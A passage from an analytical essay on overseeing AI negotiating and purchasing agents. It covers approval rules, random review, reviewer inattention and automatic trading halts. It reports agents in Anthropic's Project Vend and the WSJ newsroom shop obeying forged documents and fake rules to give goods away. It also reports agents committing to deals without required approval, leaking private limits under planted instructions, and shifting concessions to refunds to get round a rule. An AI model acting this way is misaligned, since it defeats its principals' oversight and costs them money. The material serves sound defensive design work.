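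Liu's script is harsher than current language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries. When only one side knew the other's reservation price, the uninformed side took 58% to 70% of the gains. The uninformed agents opened ambitiously, often with offers the other side could not accept, while the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents bargaining over several terms at once accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better deals.

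Relying on this weakness would be unwise. A human sales manager who learns that the buyer can pay $65,000 will use the information, and developers can train models to use it better. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. A company should therefore reveal a limit only if it would be content to pay that amount and will not raise the limit during the talks.

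### Project Vend

A company might hope to save its managers' time by having a second AI approve the first one's decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small test of this. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling to employees who haggled with it and often tried to trick it. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), better tools and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. The rules required Seymour's approval for all financial decisions and prohibited prices that left a margin below 50%.

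Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic says this may have happened in spite of the manager.

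The manager would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the discounts. As with the maintenance contract, the rule restricted one kind of concession, and the money was given away through another. Schelling noticed this in wage negotiations, where a side that has committed to a figure can still concede fringe benefits.

Seymour also missed a legal problem. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the two sides later settling the difference from the market price. Neither agent saw anything wrong until another employee pointed out that a US law of 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan. The agents had failed to escalate, and a person caught the problem by chance. A spending cap would not have caught it, because the sum was small, but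 a rule that sends every new type of contract to a person would have.

The agents also could not reliably tell who had authority. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Seymour back in the role.

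Reporters at the Wall Street Journal pushed harder. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, Anthropic lent the newsroom a shop in November 2025, and nearly 70 journalists negotiated with it. The first version ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a manager. When one reporter cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

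The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced forged papers in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long record of conversations and instructions may have made the model lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers customers.

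Anthropic attributes the manager's poor performance to Seymour and Claudius running on the same underlying model and sharing many of the same blind spots. If an agent misses 10% of bad deals and its supervisor independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same deals, 10% still get through. A company that uses an AI supervisor should therefore choose a different model for it and measure how often the supervisor and the agent make the same mistakes.

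A different model might not have been enough in the newsroom, though. Seymour heard about the board's decision from Claudius, so the forged papers reached both agents, and Anthropic did not test whether another company's model would have believed them. A supervisor also needs information that the counterparty has not supplied, in this case a list of the real directors.

Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic had Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its prices higher and more realistic. Claudius could also collect payment before it ordered an item. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafés.

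### How well models resist manipulation

Some models are much harder to manipulate than others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared several models in a simulated market where customers' agents bought from restaurants and building contractors. Some of these sellers tried to win orders with false claims or planted instructions.

| Model | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|
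| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost complete |
| GPT-4.1 | Strong |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strong, except against the more forceful planted instructions |
| GPT-4o | Weak, especially against planted instructions |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Weak, including against fake credentials and claims of popularity |

Sonnet 4.5 did best here, yet it was also the model in the newsroom's second shop. The most likely reason for the difference is that the market's manipulation was fixed text in a business's description, while the reporters could keep trying for days and change their approach after each refusal. A model's score on fixed attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do against a persistent supplier.

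A model that resists false claims can still buy badly. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, and in some tests Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second. A business could win orders just by replying fastest. Requiring, say, three quotes before a purchase would reduce this advantage without human review. For high-stakes purchases, Bansal and colleagues favour agents that assist people rather than replace them.

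Liu's experiment measured how pressure affects an agent that is supposed to ask for approval. Compared with negotiations against a cooperative counterparty, planted instructions raised the share with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points. Depending on the model, agents obeyed these instructions in 5% to 57% of cases, by revealing private details or accepting an offer that needed the principal's approval. Requests for private information under a pretext added 4 points, and false deadlines had no clear effect.

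Invented legal or policy caps, a bluffing version of Schelling's tactic, did not increase breaches either, though they may have affected the price, which the breach measure does not capture. Liu tested open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, mostly with reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may resist better.

Even without planted instructions, the models did not reliably ask for approval. Across all conditions, they made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, although asking would have taken only one turn.

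### Limits the counterparty cannot argue with

Schelling mentions trucks with a sign that reads, "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." Threatening the driver is then pointless. Enforcing a limit outside the model has the same advantage, since a supplier can't change the limit by persuading the model. In the newsroom, Seymour's ban on low prices was an instruction to a model. If a separate program had rejected any price below cost, the forged papers could not have made everything free, even if both agents had accepted them. The program would also have needed to cover refunds and credits.

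Liu tried this kind of guard with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The guard removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not significantly raise the share of negotiations that the model handled entirely correctly. It checked only binding actions, so the model still revealed its principal's limit and private facts in its messages. A filter on outgoing messages would catch some of these disclosures, but withholding the limit from the model would be more reliable.

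Confirming approval through a separate channel protects against false claims of approval. The software ignores any approval given in the conversation and looks for a record in a system that only the reviewer can write to. The record should name the supplier, the price and the terms, so that approval of one contract cannot be used for another. It should also expire, and the software should check it when committing to the deal. In Liu's experiment, the principal sometimes tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one.

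A separate channel proves that the manager approved the deal, but not that they understood it. If the approval request includes only the software's summary of the supplier's messages, a misleading supplier has influenced what the manager reads. The request should therefore include the contract itself.

Cumulative limits address harm that builds up in small amounts. Suppose a supplier overcharges by $30 on each of 100 orders. No single overcharge would justify a $40 review, but together they cost the company $3,000. A limit on each supplier's monthly total would alert someone to the pattern. The company has to count everything it gives the supplier, including fees, credits and contract extensions, or the supplier can move the overcharge to whatever the total leaves out. It also has to recognise the same supplier under another name. Even then, a supplier that knows the limit can stay just below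 it, so the limit restricts how much the company can lose but doesn't remove the supplier's reason to overcharge.

### Reviewing some deals at random

Random review addresses that reason directly. Suppose a supplier gains g = $200 by exploiting an order that nobody reviews, and loses F = $800 if a reviewer catches it, perhaps because the company gives its next orders to a rival. If the company reviews a random share r of its orders, the supplier's expected gain from exploiting one is

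(1 − r)g − rF

The supplier's expected gain from exploiting an order is zero when r = g/(g + F), which here is 200/1,000 = 20%. If the company reviews only 10% of orders, the supplier expects to gain $100 from each one it exploits. Above 20%, it expects to lose money. At $40 a review, reviewing 20% of orders costs the company an average of $8 per order.

The result depends heavily on what the supplier stands to lose:

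| Gain if unreviewed | Loss if caught | Share to review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3,800 | 5% |
| $200 | $800 | 20% |
| $2,000 | $800 | 71% |
| $200 | Nothing | 100% |

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every exploited order they see. If they catch only half, the company has to review 40% of orders instead of 20% to remove the incentive. The formula also assumes that the supplier knows roughly how likely a review is. A company therefore has reason to announce the share of orders it reviews, while keeping the selection unpredictable and outside the software's control. Schelling makes the related point that assigning watchmen in random pairs makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats.

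If the company can still penalize a supplier after the software has committed to a deal, random reviews can wait until then and need not delay the deal. A buyer that has promised its business to the winner of an automated negotiation cannot easily cancel, but it can exclude that supplier from the next round. Random reviews also cover orders the software was confident about, which a confidence threshold never sends to a person, so the company can learn how often its triggers miss something.

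Penalties do little to deter a counterparty that expects no future business, such as a stranger selling one second-hand bicycle, or an anonymous agent that can return under a new name. Verifying identities makes a lasting penalty possible. If the company cannot verify them, it has to check the deal before committing or keep the amount at stake small.

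## How well do people judge the cases that reach them?

Random review deters a supplier only if the reviewer recognises a bad order. The best recent evidence on this comes from coding agents that ask users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused requests from the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

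If the spare-parts company's managers were equally inattentive, random review would not deter suppliers. A supplier that gains $200 from exploiting an order and loses $800 if caught would still expect to gain $64 per order, even if a manager reviewed every order.

The testers had less reason to care than a manager would, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with its own automated check. Managers with a budget to protect would probably do better than the testers' 13.6%, but even a much higher rate could leave most bad deals undetected.

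In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which requests people should have refused, so the planted command is better evidence than the approval rate.

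### Why reviewers approve too readily

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two forms of over-reliance. In an error of commission, a manager might approve the $62,000 maintenance quote because the software recommends it, without considering a counteroffer. In an error of omission, the manager might overlook the clause on mid-year price rises because it isn't in the software's notice.

Managers have less reason to review escalated cases carefully when errors are rare. If 2% of the orders that reach a manager are bad, and each bad one loses $400, a careful review costs $40 and saves $8 on average. A manager who glances at each order and approves it is right 98% of the time and is arguably using the time well. This habit becomes a problem when the same manager only glances at a contract that could lose $10,000. The problem is partly due to an escalation threshold that sends managers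 many needless cases, which gives them good reason to expect that the next one is fine too.

People also seem to refuse fewer dangerous requests after they have handled many others. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Some of this drop may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Among ordinary users, 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

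Another cause is that reviewers often rely on a summary written by the software they are reviewing. If the maintenance buyer's software has misread the price-rise clause, its summary will contain the same misreading, and the manager has nothing to check it against. Automated reviewers have this problem too. The one Anthropic built to check its coding agent did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool results, so the company now hides both from it.

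The reasons given for a recommendation can affect people as much as the recommendation itself. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. For someone who valued family above achievement, one dilemma was whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for their children. One advisor recommended declining because being present matters. Another also recommended declining, but for a reason this person cared less about, which was that it would leave them free for a bigger offer later. The third appealed to family but recommended accepting, because the extra money would support the children.

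Participants most often wanted to consult the advisor who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. This advisor received 40% of the choices, about eight percentage points more than the one who matched both their values and their decision. This preference may be healthy, since an advisor who shares your priorities and still disagrees is worth hearing. It becomes a weakness if a reviewer accepts a conclusion because the reasons sound right. For example, if a manager is known to care about reliable deliveries, the software could present almost any price rise as the cost of reliability. However, Park and colleagues asked whom people would consult, not whose advice they would follow, and inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire.

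### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some health insurance reviewers work under time pressure in a contested exchange. The patient and the insurer don't haggle over a claim, but the patient wants it paid and the insurer may have reasons to refuse. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the American insurer Cigna handled some claims. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who had to sign the refusal.

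According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

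The system changed the cost of review, the c in Chow's rule. Having a nurse and then a doctor examine a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims unchecked. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which a review costing several hundred dollars would have used up.

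A manager who approves a bad spare-parts order costs their own company money, but when a Cigna doctor wrongly signs a refusal, the patient or the patient's doctor bears the loss. Cigna learns of the mistake only if someone objects, and it expected about 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have gone unchallenged. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, wanted Cigna to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

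ProPublica also reported that a congressional committee later asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair noted that patients won about 80% of appeals against refusals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Those refusals concerned requests for approval before treatment, which Cigna handles differently. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals was probably lower.

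Cigna says the reporting was full of errors. By its account, the process matches codes without algorithms or artificial intelligence, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna says nobody goes without care because the process applies only after treatment, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. It also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and most patients pay nothing extra. In a report that both sides filed in a lawsuit over the system, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, but it gave no figure of its own for how long they spent.

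The 94% figure does not settle the dispute, which is about the other 6%. Cigna's better defence is that the list may be right. If a test is unnecessary for a given diagnosis, refusing to pay is correct however briefly the doctor looks. But in that case the decision comes from the list, and the doctor's signature adds nothing. Nobody has published how many of the refusals were wrong, so the 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the reviews were cursory but much weaker evidence that the decisions were wrong.

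Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those claims because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had not handled their cases.

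Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off kept that promise. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything. (What the law requires of a reviewer more generally is the subject of a later section.)

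The case is still far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a larger group of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

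### When people overrule good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting sound recommendations. Suppose the software escalates 100 spare-parts orders, 30 of them bad. As before, accepting a bad order loses $400, refusing a good one forgoes a $300 gain, and each review costs $40. The table compares the results of three managers who review the orders with the result of accepting every order without review.

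| Manager | Bad orders caught | Good orders refused | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | $3,500 |
| Approves nearly everything | 4 of 30 | 0 of 70 | −$2,400 |
| Suspicious | 24 of 30 | 20 of 70 | −$400 |

The suspicious manager catches as many bad orders as the careful one but refuses so many good ones that the company would do slightly better without any review. A company that counts only the bad orders its managers stop would rate the two equally.

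In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a capable negotiating assistant when they are free to ignore it. They used the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' experiment, in which each of the three players privately learns what each colour of chip is worth to them. On every turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained.

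The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, played three games each. In every game, all three players had access to one form of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could use it or play unaided on any turn. Players could not see whether the others were using it.

| Form of help | How it worked | Players who preferred it | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The AI suggested a move, which the player could send, edit or ignore | 44% | +0.006 |
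| Coach | The player drafted a move and the AI commented on it | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | The AI made the move and the player could not veto it | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. The gains are shares of the most that a group could have earned. The 72 earlier groups that played without AI averaged 0.537. Groups with the Delegate available earned about 16% more than that, while the Advisor and the Coach made little difference.

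The evidence for the Delegate's advantage is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The gain described there as significant is so when tested alone (p = 0.033), but Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. For individual players, the estimated gain was 0.028, with a corrected p-value of 0.20. The baseline also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

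Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter". Offers made with the AI's help created more value than offers people made alone, but in the Advisor games people reduced that benefit by editing or ignoring the AI's suggestions. When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. On average, though, the edits removed only 0.58 chips from trades of about 12.

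Other results in the paper don't fit this explanation well. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games (158 and 160), and those offers created almost as much value (3.20 and 3.29 per trade). The larger difference was in offers that people made without help, which created 3.11 per trade in the Delegate games and 2.68 in the Advisor games. A human filter on the AI's suggestions cannot directly explain that difference. Good offers from the Delegate may have encouraged better offers from everyone, or stronger players may have chosen to play unaided in the Delegate games, a possibility Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

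Time pressure may have contributed too. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. With the Advisor or the Coach, people had to read, think and act in the remaining time, while the Delegate made the move for them.

### If people prefer control but do better without it

If a larger study confirms that people prefer to keep control and earn less when they do, a company should set its approval rules by comparing the deals its managers changed with the deals the software had proposed, not by asking managers what makes them comfortable. It should stop requiring approval for routine deals where managers' changes lead to worse deals.

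The result would not justify removing approval from every deal. Nobody in the chip game could add a harmful clause, forge a document or make an illegal promise, and no player could lose a long-standing supplier. The measured gain was also for the group as a whole, whereas a company cares about its own share. In the Delegate games, players who never delegated an offer averaged 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who did. The difference may come from which players chose to delegate, but there is no sign that delegating helped those players more than it helped the others.

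The players' preference was also reasonable given what they knew. The instructions did not mention that the AI outperformed typical players, and several players said they liked the Advisor because it left them in control. Those who wanted no help at all were not overconfident, since they rated their confidence before playing at 3.63 out of 5, lower than any other group. Park and colleagues found a similar reluctance to delegate. Their participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when they imagined consulting one, and 38% of the time when they imagined letting it act for them.

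People can keep the final say and still benefit from an AI's advice. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one of two randomly assigned groups, a neutral AI interviewed each side in confidence after the pair reached a deal, then proposed a revision. The revision replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted it, which they did 87% of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

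High acceptance here is ambiguous, like the 97% approval rate for coding agents, because people might have accepted a poor revision just as readily. Project Deal showed that satisfaction is not a reliable measure of a deal's quality either. But this procedure gives people a useful fallback, since anyone who doubts the revision can refuse it and keep the deal they negotiated themselves.

### Designing the reviewer's task

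The best-supported remedy is to send people fewer requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports it, and so does the fact that users reject 39% of the whole plans the coding agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Part of that gap arises because users may reject a harmless plan simply to get a different one. A buyer's software could similarly ask for approval once, for the complete contract, instead of for each concession. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer requests would not make an inattentive reviewer reliable.

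Cases that no longer reach a person still need to be checked. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, which suggests that some commands are hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

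In an earlier evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The check also escalates by returning control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Nobody has tested this arrangement in bargaining, where a supplier could learn what the check lets through.

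A second remedy is to show the reviewer the exact terms as well as a summary, which guards against both the software's misreadings and a supplier's misleading messages. The direct evidence comes only from Anthropic's automated reviewer, and the test with human reviewers gives reason for caution, because most of them approved the dangerous command even though it was in front of them. A dangerous term would be even easier to miss in a 40-page contract. A better display would put each changed clause beside the approved wording, so that the manager sees the new right to raise prices without searching for it.

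Asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the AI's has a large effect, but it doesn't always help. In *Choose Your Agent*, the Coach commented after players had made their own choice. Only 30.5% of players then changed the offer they had drafted, and players kept their first decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite. The Advisor went first, and 70.6% of players sent its offer unchanged. In both conditions, about seven in ten offers were sent as first drafted, whether by the player or the AI.

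This remedy therefore protects against over-reliance but makes people more likely to dismiss good advice. It suits decisions where the reviewer probably knows something that the software doesn't. For example, the company could ask a manager what a year's service is worth and what would make this supplier a bad choice before showing them the $62,000 maintenance quote. If the manager writes down $59,000, the quote needs an explanation. The software is likely to be better at calculating the cost of a payment schedule, so its answer should come first in that case.

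Zhu and colleagues suggest a different compromise, a "veto window" in which the AI's move takes effect unless the person stops it in time. They did not test it. A veto window would preserve more of the software's good proposals, but it treats a reviewer's silence as approval, so it would be a poor choice for a contract the company can't reverse.

Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether a reviewer is paying attention. The company writes a few bad deals, mixes them with the real ones and counts how many of the planted deals the reviewer refuses. Planting cases also makes bad deals more common in the reviewer's queue. If one case in 50 is bad, adding two planted ones raises the share from 2% to nearly 6% and requires only two extra reviews. Anthropic's study shows that the method can measure attention, but it did not test whether people who expect planted cases become more careful.

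The planted cases should include good deals that look unusual, or managers can pass by refusing anything strange. A few cases also provide little evidence about one manager. A manager who catches eight of ten could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%, so a company should pool results across managers or over several months before it relaxes a threshold or replaces a reviewer. The system must also stop an approved planted case from reaching a supplier, who might otherwise hold the company to it.

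## What happens when decisions come faster than a person can review them?

Even an attentive reviewer can't help if they answer after the offer has expired. In the earlier example, the maintenance supplier's $62,000 quote expires on Friday, say at 5 p.m., while the manager is away. The software could accept the quote or refuse it. It could also leave its own earlier offer of, say, $59,000 open, or suspend its talks with every supplier until someone reviews them.

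| Default | If the deadline is real | If the deadline is a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Saves $3,000 against the rival's quote, unless the contract contains a harmful clause | Pays $62,000 when the supplier would have taken less |
| Refuse | Buys from the rival for $3,000 more | The supplier returns on Monday |
| Hold | Same as refusing, unless the supplier takes the $59,000 | The supplier returns or takes the $59,000 |
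| Halt everything | Same as refusing, plus any other quotes that expire meanwhile | Other talks stall for nothing |

Without a deadline, holding a decision for review is usually the best default because its only drawback is delay. But if an offer expires at 5 p.m. on Friday, holding it past then amounts to refusing it, so the software has to either refuse or proceed without review.

The spare-parts buyer's software asks a person about an order when its confidence, p, is between 0.13 and 0.90. If nobody can answer, it needs a cutoff within that range for accepting or refusing orders itself. With the same $400 loss and $300 gain as before, accepting is better than refusing when 300p > 400(1 − p), or p > 0.57. The software should refuse if it has no usable estimate of p, as when it escalated because of an unfamiliar clause or suspected manipulation.

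The formula also leaves out how suppliers respond to the default. If they learn that orders are approved when nobody replies, they will send their doubtful ones on Friday afternoons. If the default is rejection, a supplier that sets a short deadline can lose the sale. The maintenance supplier makes $4,000 at a price of $62,000, so it has good reason to extend its deadline if the deadline is a bluff.

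Refusing loses some good deals. Suppose a supplier who is bluffing about the deadline would settle for $60,000 on Monday. Refusing costs the company $3,000 when the deadline is real, and accepting costs it $2,000 when the deadline is a bluff. Refusing is cheaper on average as long as fewer than 40% of deadlines are real. Before refusing or accepting, the software should ask the supplier to wait until Monday, which takes one message.

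These calculations assume that a person, if available, could review the offer. In financial markets, software trades thousands of times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. People can only set limits in advance and decide when to stop the software.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. This became known as the flash crash. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the joint findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fall to a fund manager's $4.1 billion sale of E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The manager's software aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When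 other firms' software began passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, volume rose, so the manager's software sold faster into a falling market. A price threshold could have triggered a pause for a person to decide whether to continue the sale.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the software sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000.

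At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's Stop Logic system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. To guard against this chain reaction, the system briefly stops matching buyers with sellers when waiting stop orders would carry the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

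Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund manager's software kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a single episode can't show what would have happened without it. Five seconds is too short for a person to review much, so the pause mainly gave other software time to adjust and buyers time to place orders.

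The pause did not protect individual shares, whose own crisis began at about 2:45. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few serious buyers and sellers remained. Some orders were then filled at stub quotes (placeholder prices far from the market that dealers posted only because they had to quote something), and a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

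A stub quote is an extreme case of an offer that nobody intends to honour. A company has a milder form of the same problem when its software leaves an offer open while waiting for a manager, because the supplier can choose the best time to accept. Held offers should therefore expire automatically.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software kept buying and selling. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

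In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the order. But in 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to stop it and had never retested Power Peg.

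On 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails at about 8:01 a.m. that named the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept trading on 212 customer orders as if they had not been filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

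Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed positions without their limits, generated no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, Knight would have crossed it in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

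Staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It was losing about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting first and diagnosing later would have been much cheaper, even at the risk of a false alarm.

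Knight's software emailed people about the fault 97 times, starting about an hour and a half before the losses began. Nobody was responsible for acting on the emails, so they did not amount to human oversight. The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the loss by including these messages in its monitoring or by having a second technician check the installation.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send bad orders for different reasons.

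Stopping also would not have undone the trades already made. If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, it would still have had to unwind about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate. A company that halts its buying software still has every contract the software accepted, and somebody has to decide what to do about them.

### Layers of limits and halts

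Markets use several kinds of automatic stop because each misses something.

| Layer | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, looks like a duplicate or would take the firm past its financial limit | That order, before it reaches the market |
| Price band | A price too far from recent trades | Trades outside the band and, if the price stays there, all trading in that share |
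| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a whole share index | All trading in shares |
| Kill switch | A person's command, or excessive losses or activity | Everything that one firm or system is sending |

A pre-trade limit is the closest equivalent to an authority limit enforced by code. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have such limits, and Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied. But the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies if their losses grew too large, but not for the router.

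Price bands were a response to the flash crash. In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute halts for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). US exchanges later replaced these halts with moving bands, typically 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies' shares. The bands prevent trades at bad prices, whereas the halts took effect only after the price had moved. Knight had a similar control, a cap that kept its orders within 9.5% of the market price. It was little use because it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 orders, and would not have blocked errors that moved the price by less than 9.5%.

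Market-wide trading halts in the US have had three thresholds since 2013. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

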